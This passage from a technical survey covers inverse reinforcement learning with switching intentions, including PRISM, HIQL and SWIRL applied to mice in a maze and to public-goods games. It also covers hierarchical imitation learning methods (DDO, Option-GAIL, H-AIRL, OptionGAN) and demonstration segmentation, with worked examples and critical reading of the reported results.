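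*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents PRISM, the most recent of the four methods. PRISM computes how likely each label is with a recurrent neural network. The network updates a summary of the recording at every step, so the user no longer has to decide how far back the relevant history goes.

| Method | What the next reward depends on | How the reward changes | Planning problems per round |
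|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | The current weights | Gradually | One per time step |
| HIQL | The current label | In jumps | One per label |
| SWIRL | The current label and state | In jumps | One per label, over recent histories |
| PRISM | A learned summary of the recording so far | In jumps | One per label |

### Turning choices into rewards

HIQL and PRISM share a fast way to find each reward when the world's transition probabilities are known. Under the softmax model with $\beta=1$, the difference between two actions' Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

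$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi(b\mid s)$$

If a demonstrator in some cell steps right 85% of the time and left 15%, stepping right is worth $\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx1.73$ more than stepping left. Subtracting the discounted values of the next states leaves the difference in immediate reward, and a small system of linear equations in each state gives the rewards. These equations determine only the differences between actions in the same state. The overall level of reward in each state is a convention of the solution, so comparing rewards at the water port and the entrance requires care.

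Because the method can assign a separate reward to every action in every state, it can reproduce any policy that gives each action nonzero probability, by setting $Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and solving for $r$. The best-fitting reward therefore makes the recorded actions exactly as likely as a policy obtained by counting actions under each label. A high likelihood on new recordings supports the labels and the policies but doesn't show whether the rewards are right.

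Ke and colleagues point out that SWIRL without history reduces to an autoregressive hidden Markov model when each action leads with certainty to a different next state. This model is a standard tool in neuroscience that divides animal movement into segments without using rewards. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Sheng and colleagues tested their rewards in a changed environment, such as one with the water moved, where a reward should predict behavior better than a policy.

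### Inside PRISM

At step $i$, PRISM's network receives an observation $\varphi_i$ and returns a weight $f_{ik}$ for each label $k$. The weight also depends on earlier observations through the network's summary. Multiplying it by the probability of the recorded action under that label's policy $\pi_k$, and rescaling, gives the posterior probability of the label:

$$w_{ik}=\frac{f_{ik}\,\pi_k(a_i\mid s_i)}{\sum_{j}f_{ij}\,\pi_j(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

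Suppose the network gives "heading for cell 5" a weight of 0.8 and "heading for cell 1" a weight of 0.2, and the robot then steps left. If the step has probability 0.15 under the first label and 0.85 under the second, multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.12 and 0.17. The posterior is about 0.41 for cell 5 and 0.59 for cell 1, so one step has made cell 1 the more likely label.

The maximization step looks for new parameters that increase the expected log-probability of labels and actions. For one trajectory, this quantity is

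$$\underbrace{\sum_{i}\sum_{k}w_{ik}\log f_{ik}}_{\text{network only}}+\sum_{k}\underbrace{\sum_{i}w_{ik}\log\pi_k(a_i\mid s_i)}_{\text{reward } r_k \text{ only}}$$

The logarithm turns each product of a network weight and an action probability into a sum, so no term contains both. The program can train the network by itself and then solve $K$ separate reward problems, weighting step $i$ by $w_{ik}$ in problem $k$. HIQL's objective splits in the same way, with the chain's transition probabilities in place of the network.

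PRISM differs from HIQL in how it computes the posteriors. In a Markov chain, neighboring labels affect each other, so the algorithm has to consider every pair of labels at every step. With $n$ steps and $K$ labels, this takes on the order of $nK^2$ operations. PRISM treats the labels as independent given the observations, which reduces the number of operations to the order of $nK$. For 500 steps and three labels, that is roughly 1,500 operations instead of 4,500.

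The saving in computation matters little for small problems. On the mouse data described below, computing the posteriors took 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second round, and solving for the rewards took most of the rest. On the robot data, the posteriors took nearly half of each round, so a faster calculation could help more there.

Independence also has a disadvantage. In a Markov chain, later steps help to interpret earlier ones, as with the corridor robot's single step left, but PRISM's standard network runs forward only, so later steps cannot change an earlier step's label. PRISM can include penalties that discourage the network's weights from changing between neighboring steps. Sheng and colleagues used these penalties on the mouse data, so the long, coherent segments they found there are partly a result of the penalties.

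### A hidden frustration counter

To test whether PRISM can detect a switch that depends on accumulated experience, Sheng and colleagues simulated a demonstrator on a 5-by-5 grid. The demonstrator starts out heading for the far corner but can switch to a policy of returning to the starting corner. Each encounter with a barrier adds one to a hidden counter $c$, which resets after a switch. The probability of switching is $\min(0.15c,\,0.9)$, so it is 15% after the first encounter and 30% after the second.

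Sheng and colleagues generated 1,024 trajectories and fitted PRISM, HIQL and three methods that infer a single reward. PRISM made held-out actions most likely, and in the example they show, its posterior followed the counter and changed sharply after repeated encounters. They also measured how far the value of each learned policy fell from the demonstrator's under the true reward:

| Method | Error, heading for the goal | Error, returning to the start |
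|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| HIQL, two rewards | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| Inverse action-value iteration, one reward | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error under both intentions, but a single reward had a lower error for the goal. PRISM's advantage over HIQL was also modest, even though the experiment was built around the kind of memory that HIQL lacks. SWIRL, which they did not include in this test, would have been a more informative comparison because its switching probability can depend on whether the demonstrator is at a barrier.

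### Mice in a labyrinth

The main shared test for these methods is a set of recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. For seven hours, mice explored a dark maze with 127 places, entering and leaving freely. At each place a mouse could turn left, turn right, reverse or stay. Ten mice had restricted access to water beforehand, and one end of the maze had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had unrestricted access.

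Zhu and colleagues fitted HIQL and dynamic IRL to each group. HIQL predicted held-out behavior better, and they conclude that mice change their aims abruptly. The evidence for this is mixed. In a simulated grid, HIQL outperformed dynamic IRL even when each had only one reward, so some of its lead came from how it solves for rewards. The simulated demonstrator was designed to switch abruptly, yet dynamic IRL could still recover one of the two policies more accurately than HIQL, with an error of 2.97 against 5.58. In the maze, however, adding a second reward improved HIQL's predictions considerably and those of dynamic IRL only slightly, which supports abrupt changes.

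For the thirsty mice, HIQL found a policy of going to the water port and another of returning to the entrance and staying there, which Zhu and colleagues called "thirsty" and "tired". The thirsty policy was more probable early in a visit, and the tired policy gradually replaced it. Individual mice could still have switched abruptly, because these probabilities are averaged over 200 trajectories and the switches could have happened at different times.

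Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings of the thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each and fitted PRISM with three labels, which they named "water", "home" and "explore". The average log-likelihood on held-out data was -0.65 for PRISM and -0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, PRISM typically assigned a probability of about 52% to the action the mouse took and SWIRL about 48%, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions.

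It is unclear whether this comparison is fair. In the experiments with discrete states, PRISM's observation $\varphi_i$ includes the action $a_i$, and Sheng and colleagues do not state how they calculated the held-out score. If they used these weights to score the same action, the network had already seen the action it was being tested on. Suppose a robot chooses left or right by tossing a coin, and each direction has a label that gives it a probability of 0.85. A network that sees the chosen direction can always select the matching label, so the action gets a probability of 0.85 although nobody could predict it more than half the time. The "probabilities" of left and right would then add up to 1.7. A valid score would use only weights computed before the action. The posteriors can still be useful for describing a finished recording, where using the action does no harm.

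The choice of network also made a large difference. With three labels and a transformer instead of the recurrent network, the held-out score was -0.87, the same as with a single reward.

### Phases of a robot's work

BridgeData V2 is a large collection of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm to manipulate objects. PRISM needs a finite list of states, so Sheng and colleagues passed each camera image through a pretrained vision model and grouped the results into 2,048 states. They also grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions. On average, a quarter of the states in a trajectory occurred only once in it, which leaves little data for estimating where each action leads from those states. PRISM uses these transition probabilities to separate immediate from future reward. One version of HIQL does not need them, and Sheng and colleagues propose extending PRISM in the same way.

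With four labels, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that Sheng and colleagues called approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. The boundaries looked consistent across different objects and settings, which is encouraging for a method that received no human labels. However, Sheng and colleagues judged this from example recordings and did not compare the boundaries with human-marked ones. All four phases also correspond closely to how the arm and gripper are moving, so a method that only grouped similar movements might have found them too.

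These methods are still limited to finite lists of states. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes an alternative that represents behavior with reusable patterns and extends to free movement. The method can also derive changing rewards from those patterns, but this requires a sum over states that is practical only in discrete settings, so the rewards were checked only in those settings.

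### Choosing and naming the intentions

These results don't establish how many intentions the mice had. Zhu and colleagues chose two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). Sheng and colleagues chose three for the same thirsty mice, partly to compare directly with SWIRL and partly because gains were smaller beyond three. But PRISM's held-out score kept improving, from -0.65 with three labels to -0.52 with six. On the robot data it rose from -1.81 with two labels to -0.82 with six and had not leveled off. Sheng and colleagues stopped at four because further labels produced very short segments that they could not name. If the network's weights used the action being scored, more labels would improve the score even when the labels corresponded to nothing in the behavior.

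Zhu and colleagues defend choosing the number of intentions by hand because it lets researchers select a level of detail that suits their question. That is reasonable for description, but it means that the number a paper reports is partly the researchers' choice. In another experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, and the rewarded side changed from time to time. BIC was consistent with either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues preferred three because they made more biological sense. They named the three intentions "exploitation", "disengaged" and "exploration". The mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time, respectively. Under "exploration", a mouse tended to switch sides after every trial, whether or not it had received water. A reward for switching sides reproduces this pattern but does not explain why the mouse switched.

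The names given to inferred rewards need evidence from outside the model. The maze data provide some for thirst, which the experimenters controlled. HIQL found a policy aimed at the water in the water-restricted group and an exploratory policy in the other. The experimenters had no comparable measure of tiredness, and a mouse might return to the entrance for other reasons. Brain recordings offer another check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared rewards inferred from the behavior of freely moving mice with measured dopamine, a chemical signal related to reward, and found a correlation of about 0.3. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and the method inferred a single reward that did not switch.

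The problem is smaller when designers define the intentions beforehand. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) built a robot that helps people assemble parts. It tracks which assembly location a person is working toward and whether the person wants help, using a fixed probability that each intention persists. The robot also checks whether it has mistakenly inferred a request for help, so it can detect some errors during the task and return to working independently.

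### Switching in public-goods games

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied HIQL to people's decisions about whether to cooperate. In a public-goods game, each player receives money every round and chooses how much to put into a shared project. If each unit contributed returns 0.4 to each of four players, the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor loses 0.6. Contributions usually start well above zero and decline, and existing theories leave many individual patterns unexplained.

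Hausladen and colleagues collected 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people. They grouped players whose contributions followed similar courses, even if the turning points came in different rounds, and then fitted HIQL with two intentions, cooperating and defecting. The action was a player's contribution, and the state was the average contribution of the others. Some groups cooperated or defected throughout. Another group, the "Switchers", often changed between the two intentions and made up 21.4% of participants. They regard this switching as a distinct way of deciding rather than noise.

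The statistics give that interpretation limited support. Moving from one intention to two improved the held-out log-likelihood by 0.66 but raised BIC by 75.2, which favors a single intention. Switchers also changed intention with a probability of 39–48% per round. At 50%, the current intention would not help predict the next, and the two policies would make the same predictions as a single policy that averages them, which HIQL can represent with one reward. With equal switching rates in both directions, the correlation between successive intentions is 0.22 at 39% and 0.04 at 48%, so little in these players' behavior distinguishes two alternating intentions from one erratic policy.

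Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in twenty-round games and none in thirty-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people explore at first and commit to a strategy when they have more time. Comparing the first seven rounds of all the games would test this, because early switching should be similar across games if they are right. They advise being patient when someone briefly stops contributing. This advice requires only that Switchers often start contributing again, whether or not they have two intentions.

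## Learning options and their rewards from unsegmented demonstrations

A changing reward describes what the demonstrator was pursuing, but to repeat the task, a robot also needs a policy for each part and a rule for moving to the next. Options provide both. If every step of a recording were labeled with the active option, one could clone each option's policy from the steps where it was active. Most recordings have no such labels, so the methods in this section infer the labels and the policies together.

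These methods share a two-level model. Each option has a policy $\pi_h$ and usually a termination condition $\psi_h$, and a *high-level policy* $\pi_{\text{hi}}(h\mid s)$ chooses the next option when one ends.

### Maximum likelihood

In *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017) look for the two-level policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. Their method, Discovery of Deep Options (DDO), uses neural networks to represent the policies and each option's probability of ending.

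Because the probability that an option ends depends on the state, the same action can have different likely explanations in different states. Suppose that in the corridor "go to 5" ends with probability 0.9 in cell 5 and 0.05 elsewhere, and that the next option is equally likely to be "go to 5" or "go to 1". The robot follows its current option's direction 85% of the time and otherwise slips, stepping the other way. After walking right for a while, it takes one step left and the recording stops. A change of option is about 4.6 times as probable as a slip if the robot took that step from cell 5, but a slip is about seven times as probable as a change if it took the step from cell 3.

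DDO scores a candidate policy by adding up the probabilities of all the ways options could have started and ended. Eight steps and two options allow up to 65,536 combinations, but a *forward-backward* pass computes the sum in time proportional to the length of the recording. The forward pass computes, for each step and option, the probability of everything recorded so far with that option active. The backward pass computes the probability of everything that follows. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the probability that the option was active at that step, given the whole recording.

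These probabilities then act as weights in the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the networks:

$$\nabla L=\sum_{t,h}\Big[u_t(h)\,\nabla\log\pi_h(a_t\mid s_t)+v_t(h)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{hi}}(h\mid s_t)+e_t(h)\,\nabla\log\psi_h(s_{t+1})+w_t(h)\,\nabla\log\big(1-\psi_h(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_t(h)$ is the probability that option $h$ was active at step $t$, $v_t(h)$ that it had just been chosen, $e_t(h)$ that it ended after the step, and $w_t(h)$ that it continued. The last two terms stop one step before the end of the recording. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out, so DDO needs neither a model of them nor a planner. Daniel and colleagues fitted a similar model in 2016 with expectation-maximization, which requires a full optimization in every round, whereas DDO takes one gradient step.

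In a grid of four rooms, a program taking the best routes to an apple produced 50 recordings of 1,000 steps each. DDO found four options, two for moving between the upper and lower rooms and two for moving from side to side. Fox and colleagues then added these options to the available actions and ran DDO again, which produced options that each led to a particular room. A reinforcement learner with the options earned about as much reward after 1,000 episodes as one without them earned after 5,000.

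They also applied DDO to five Atari games, using recordings of a partly trained program instead of an expert. The options sped up further learning in four of the games, although the researchers had tuned the number of options for the best performance. On recordings of surgical training tasks, 72% of DDO's boundaries had exactly one human mark within a 300-millisecond window, compared with 14% for random guessing. This measure does not count the human marks DDO missed.

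Options that help a learner explore may not be the ones the demonstrator used. In a grid with two rooms, DDO first found one option for leaving each room. When the researchers started it from a preliminary clustering of the data, it instead found one option that led from either room to the center and another that led from the center into the rooms. They note that the second set might be easier to plan with, but there is no better reason to attribute one set to the demonstrator than the other.

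### A guarantee for one version

Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, proved that under certain conditions, enough data can recover the right options when the demonstrator really uses them. They corrected an error in Daniel and colleagues' algorithm, which ignored how the current option affects future states. They also changed the model slightly so that an option that has not ended can still "fail" with a small fixed probability, in which case a random option takes over. The proof requires the influence of the distant past to fade over time, and these failures ensure that it does.

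Let $\theta^*$ be the demonstrator's true parameters and $\theta^{(n)}$ the estimate after $n$ rounds. For a long enough recording, with high probability,

$$\|\theta^{(n)}-\theta^*\|\le\kappa^n\,\|\theta^{(0)}-\theta^*\|+\frac{\Delta}{1-\kappa}$$

The number $\kappa$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each round, and $\Delta$ is an allowance for limited data that shrinks as the recording gets longer. If $\kappa=0.5$, $\Delta=0.05$ and the initial error is 1, the error is at most about 0.13 after five rounds, but further rounds can't bring this bound below 0.1.

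The result assumes that the demonstrator follows this kind of model, that the user knows the number of options and the failure probability, and that the first guess is close to the truth. It also requires $\kappa<1$, which Zhang and Paschalidis could not verify even in their own example, a world with four states, two options and three unknown parameters. In that example the error fell quickly at first, and it was smaller for recordings of 10,000 steps than for recordings of 5,000. But after about 300 rounds it rose slightly because some runs settled on poor solutions, so Zhang and Paschalidis suggest stopping early. In *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021) developed a version that updates its estimates as data arrive, and found that it outperformed the original under certain conditions.

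### Learning against a discriminator

DDO is a form of behavior cloning, so one mistake can take the robot to states the demonstrator never visited and lead to more mistakes. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, reduces this problem by letting the policy act in the environment during training and comparing the results with the demonstration.

The comparison uses the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

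$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

A second network, the *discriminator* $D$, estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out, its training objective is

$$\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

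The best discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the demonstrator's and learner's occupancies. If the demonstrator produces a pair three times as often as the learner, $D$ is 0.75. The learner receives more reward for pairs with higher $D$, so reinforcement learning moves it toward pairs the demonstrator produces more often than it does. The two networks train in alternation. When the occupancies match, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and every action gets the same reward, which is why GAIL gives a policy but no reward, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out.

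*Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine, builds a reward $f$ into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The learner's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The second term rewards randomness, so the learner is trained to reach high values of $f$ while keeping its policy as random as possible. At the end of training $D$ is again 1/2, but this time $f$ does not become constant.

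The learned $f$ is of limited use in a changed environment. Setting $D=1/2$ in the formula gives $f(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities. With this reward and the same bonus for randomness, the best policy is still the demonstrator's, even after the environment changes. A robot trained this way would keep pushing against an obstacle in cell 4, just as a cloned policy does. Fu and colleagues also proposed a version whose reward depends only on the state, intended to transfer to new environments.

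### What options add to the comparison

Matching state-action pairs is not enough for the corridor, because a discriminator given only single pairs cannot tell patrolling from wandering. Over a long recording, a robot that walks back and forth between the ends without stopping produces each of eight state-action pairs equally often. So does a robot that turns around at the ends but chooses left or right with equal probability in cells 2, 3 and 4.

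*Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the comparison to options. Its method, Option-GAIL, matches an occupancy measure over the state, the action, the current option $o$ and the previous option $o'$, so the discriminator becomes $D(s,a,o,o')$. The previous option matters because a wanderer could choose "go to 5" or "go to 1" afresh at every step and still match the patrol on states, actions and current options. The discriminator needs $o'$ to detect that the wanderer, unlike the patrol, switches options in the middle of the corridor.

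The demonstration has no option labels, so Jing and colleagues alternate between sampling options for the recorded steps with the learner's current policy and updating both levels of that policy, as in expectation-maximization. The update aims to bring the learner's occupancy closer to that of the labeled demonstration. They prove that this procedure converges and report that it consistently outperformed the alternatives across a variety of tasks.

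A procedure can converge to an unhelpful answer. If the learner currently uses one option for everything, the first step assigns that option to the whole demonstration. The options then carry no information, and the wanderer matches the patrol again. In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) similarly argue that Option-GAIL may degenerate into a single policy for the whole task because its objective does not tie options to behavior.

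### Directed information

One way to create that tie is to reward the learner when options and behavior carry information about each other. Earlier methods gave each trajectory a single label and did this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, explain why this does not work when the label changes during a trajectory. Inferring the label at step $t$ would require the whole trajectory, which an agent that is still acting does not yet have.

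*Directed information* uses only the past. For a trajectory $\tau$ and a sequence of options $c$, it is

$$I(\tau\to c)=\sum_t\Big[H(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1})-H(c_t\mid c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t})\Big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an agent in the four rooms has just finished an option, and its past options leave two equally likely continuations. If the position of the apple determines which one it chooses, this choice adds one bit to the directed information. If the agent tosses a coin, it adds nothing. In Sharma and colleagues' model, the trajectory up to step $t$ comes before the choice of $c_t$, so the measure ties each option to the circumstances that led to it.

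The first stage of training fits two networks to the demonstrations. One infers the current option from the state and the previous option, and the other predicts the action from the state and the current option. The second stage freezes the option-inferring network, which serves as the high-level policy, and uses GAIL to improve the policies for the individual options.

One of their tests closely resembles the corridor. An agent draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it counterclockwise, so it moves in two different directions at the same point. At first the method divided the drawing into semicircles, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is also a valid solution. After they added a penalty for changing options, it learned one option for each direction. They could then run these two options in the opposite order to produce a drawing that nobody had demonstrated, which a single policy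 could not do.

Chen and colleagues also use directed information, but with different timing. In their formula, the trajectory up to step $t$ includes the action that the option itself produced. They maximize a lower bound:

$$\sum_t\Big[H(c_t\mid \tau_{1:t-1},c_{1:t-1})-H(c_t\mid \tau_{1:t},c_{1:t-1})\Big]$$

This quantity measures how much an option's effects reveal about which option was chosen. It is zero if every option behaves the same way or the agent always uses the same one. They object that Sharma and colleagues left the first entropy term out of their training objective. Without it, an agent that uses a single option gets the best possible score, although Sharma and colleagues' agents could not exploit this because their high-level policy was frozen.

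The term discourages collapse into one option but not rapid switching. Suppose a corridor robot follows its current option's direction 85% of the time. If it picks an option at random at each step with a coin toss, each step contributes 0.39 bits. If it keeps its previous option 90% of the time, each step contributes only 0.15 bits, because the option was already easy to guess from the previous one. Only the rest of the objective, which compares the learner with the demonstration, can favor persistent options.

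### Hierarchical AIRL

Chen and colleagues combine this term with AIRL. They extend the state to include the previous option, and the action to include the new option. AIRL then applies as before, with a reward $f$ that depends on the state, the action and both options. As in Option-GAIL, the algorithm alternates between sampling options for the demonstrations and training against the discriminator, but a separate network infers the options. Both levels of the policy keep learning throughout.

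H-AIRL was tested on three simulated robot tasks. The one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker have to move forward, and the robot in AntPusher has to push a box aside to enter a room. The ablations removed the directed-information term or replaced AIRL with GAIL. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | H-AIRL | Without directed information | With GAIL instead of AIRL |
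|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,140 ± 712 | 3,502 ± 111 | 1,841 ± 401 | 2,574 ± 920 |
| Walker | 5,318 ± 100 | 4,354 ± 193 | 3,951 ± 631 | 3,813 ± 713 |
| AntPusher | 116 ± 4 | 114 ± 3 | 82 ± 40 | 80 ± 30 |

Removing directed information cut the return by almost half on Hopper and by more than a quarter on AntPusher. On Walker the drop was only 9%, well within the variation between runs. With three runs per method, the Hopper and AntPusher results are suggestive, and the Walker result is weak evidence either way. H-AIRL also scored higher than its demonstrator on Hopper, which is possible because return measures success at the task rather than how accurately the policy imitates the demonstrator.

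In the same experiments, Option-GAIL did better than GAIL, and Directed-Info GAIL did worse. Sharma and colleagues had reported better results for their method, Directed-Info GAIL, which scored about the same as GAIL on Hopper (3,662 against 3,623) and slightly higher on Walker (5,084 against 4,858). Chen and colleagues used the original code and attribute the method's worse performance to its frozen high-level policy. But each group trained its own demonstrators, so the discrepancy between their results could have other causes.

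The results in both papers support adding adversarial training to cloning. On Hopper, Sharma and colleagues' first stage alone scored only 499. But adversarial training was not enough for a task in which a robot arm picks up an object and moves it to a goal. Although their method correctly divided the demonstrations into picking and placing, the learned policy reached the object and repeatedly failed to grasp it, as did GAIL's. Performance improved when they also trained the policy to copy the demonstrator's actions.

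A later extension, *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), learns several tasks at once, so demonstrations of one task can help train options for another.

### Options without persistence, training without a discriminator

In *OptionGAN* (Henderson, Chang and colleagues, 2017), by contrast, every option ends after one step, and the high-level policy chooses again from the current state alone. Each option has its own policy and its own discriminator, which serves as its reward. The discriminators compare only states, so the demonstrations do not need to include actions. The high-level policy learns to favor whichever discriminator has the lowest error in a given state, which drives the options to specialize.

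Such a policy has no memory, so it cannot produce the corridor robot's round trip. It is better suited to separating different kinds of demonstration. Henderson and colleagues recorded simulated robots moving under four levels of gravity, from half to one and a half times Earth's, and trained a learner under normal gravity. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the learner's average return over ten trials was 1,296 with a single reward and policy, 1,679 with two options and 2,219 with four, compared with the demonstrators' average of 4,157. When the demonstrators and learner had the same gravity, the benefit of options was smaller and less consistent. On Hopper, a single reward and policy did slightly better than either two or four options.

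Seo and Unhelkar's IDIL (2024) keeps the hidden label, which they call the intent, but drops the discriminator. It alternates between estimating the intent at each step and learning a policy that depends on it, which avoids the instability of adversarial training. Seo and Unhelkar also evaluate how well the method infers intents, which a high return alone does not show.

### Which methods return a reward

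| Method | Policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| DDO | Options and a high-level policy | None |
| GAIL | One policy | None |
| Option-GAIL, Directed-Info GAIL | Options and a high-level policy | None |
| H-AIRL | Options and a high-level policy | One function of state, action and both options |
| OptionGAN | One policy per option and a high-level policy | One discriminator per option |

Henderson and colleagues describe their discriminators as rewards, but the discriminators are trained adversarially, like GAIL's, and should also become flat when the learner matches the demonstrator. The gravity experiment does not show that these rewards transfer, because the discriminators and policies were trained together under normal gravity. A stronger test would hold the rewards fixed and use them to train a new policy in a different environment.

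H-AIRL formally returns a reward, and Chen and colleagues prove that this reward explains the demonstrator's behavior if training reaches its optimum. But at that optimum, like AIRL's reward, it contains no information beyond what is in the policy, because it equals the logarithm of the two-level policy's probabilities. The H-AIRL experiments measure the policy's return on the original tasks and do not test the reward separately. These methods are no more useful than a policy for predicting what the demonstrator would do in a changed environment.

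### When options collapse

Fox and colleagues describe two ways in which a two-level model can fit the data without finding any structure. In the first, a single option never ends, and it can represent any ordinary policy if its network is flexible enough. In the second, each option consists of one action and ends immediately, so the high-level policy makes every decision. If the demonstrator's actions depend only on the current state, both can fit a recording as well as any meaningful set of options. Both do worse on the corridor round trip, because neither can store which way the robot was going.

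In the Hopper and Walker benchmarks, the demonstrators were neural networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without options. Their behavior may have recurring phases, such as the jumping, mid-air and landing phases that Sharma and colleagues found, but there was no true sequence of options to recover. A higher return on these tasks is therefore evidence that options make learning easier, but it doesn't show that a method has found how the demonstrator organized the task.

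The data may not favor persistent options, so researchers build in a preference for them. Fox and colleagues restrict the high-level policy, in the extreme case making it choose options uniformly at random, so that it cannot produce behavior that the options should produce. This seemed to help in the four rooms. With a more flexible high-level policy, one option specialized in crossing a small passage, and reaching some rooms took three options instead of two. Sharma and colleagues penalize switching for the same purpose as the penalties in PRISM, and other methods penalize the length of the description that the options provide.

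Forcing the learner to use all its options can hurt performance. Henderson and colleagues trained four options with a strong penalty for uneven use, and each option was active about a quarter of the time. When they relaxed the penalty, performance rose quickly, and in one experiment two options went unused while the other two handled 62% and 38% of the steps. An unused option may therefore mean only that the user asked for too many.

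All of these methods need the number of options, or at least a maximum, to be set in advance. *DDCO* (2017), which extends DDO to continuous movements, chooses the number by cross-validation, comparing how well each candidate predicts recordings left out of training. Zhang and Paschalidis also recommend this in practice, although their guarantee assumes that the number is known. Cross-validation protects against fitting noise, but the number it selects depends on the kind of network used. A less flexible network may need three options to imitate a demonstrated curve that a more flexible one can follow with one.

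## Cutting demonstrations into skills

Option learning fits the labels and the policies at the same time. Many roboticists instead cut the recording into pieces first and then learn a policy for each piece. They call a reusable piece a *skill*, which is much the same as an option. Cutting requires a definition of change but not a model of what the demonstrator wanted. Different definitions put the boundaries in different places.

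### A change in dynamics

In a smooth movement, the arm's position at each moment follows closely from its position a moment earlier. Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues (2012), in *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations*, cut a recording where this relation changes. Each skill $z$ has its own matrix $A_z$, and the recorded position $y_t$ follows

$$y_t=A_{z_t}\,y_{t-1}+e_t(z_t)$$

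where $e_t$ is noise whose size depends on the skill. In one dimension, $A=0.9$ describes a hand that slows down as it nears the origin, and $A=1.1$ describes one that speeds away from it.

The labels form a Markov chain that tends to stay in the current skill. The prior over skills is a *beta process*, which lets each recording use its own subset of a shared, unlimited library. One recording can therefore contain a skill that the others lack without affecting the rest of the segmentation. Niekum and colleagues ran a sampler ten times for 1,000 rounds each and kept the most probable result.

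They tested the method on a simulated robot that picked up a red block, returned to its starting position, placed the block on a green one and returned again. The model gave grasping and placing the same label, because in both the arm moves down, changes its grip and moves back up. On a real robot that fetched a marker and drew an X on a whiteboard, reaching for the marker and drawing also shared a label. A robot has to tell such actions apart to repeat the task, so the researchers compared where the segments ended relative to each object. If similar segments ended at about the same position relative to the marker, for example, they linked those segments to the marker. With this addition, the robot completed the whiteboard task in three new arrangements.

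Dynamics can thus separate kinds of movement, but information about their purpose has to come from elsewhere. Some movements have no purpose in the task. In three of the seven whiteboard recordings, a twitch in the robot's shoulder, apparently caused by the teacher taking hold of the arm, became a separate skill. Transition state clustering, a related method for surgical recordings, reduces this problem by keeping only the changes that recur across recordings.

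### A change in the value function

Another method, CST, cuts a demonstration where the predictors of future reward change (Konidaris, Kuindersma and colleagues, 2012, *Robot Learning from Demonstration by Constructing Skill Trees*). The user supplies a reward for the whole task, such as -1 per step, and CST computes the demonstrator's discounted return from each recorded state onward. It then predicts these returns with a weighted sum of features. A new skill begins when one set of weights no longer fits, or when different features fit better. If a robot drives through a door and then picks up a key, distance from the door predicts the return at first, and distance from the key predicts it later.

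At time $t$, CST considers every earlier time $j$ at which the current skill might have begun and every set of features $q$:

$$P_t(j,q)=\underbrace{P(j,t,q)}_{\text{fit since } j}\;\underbrace{p(q)}_{\text{prior}}\;\underbrace{\big(1-G(t-j-1)\big)}_{\text{skill lasts this long}}\;\underbrace{P_j^{\text{MAP}}}_{\text{best account up to } j}$$

Because CST stores the best account up to each $j$, it needn't search every possible segmentation, and it can run while the data arrive. The first factor averages over all possible weights, which penalizes needlessly complicated models. The user sets the expected length of a skill, which was 50 steps, or about six seconds, in the main robot experiment. With that setting and six equally probable sets of features, CST adds a cut only if it makes the data about 300 times as probable.

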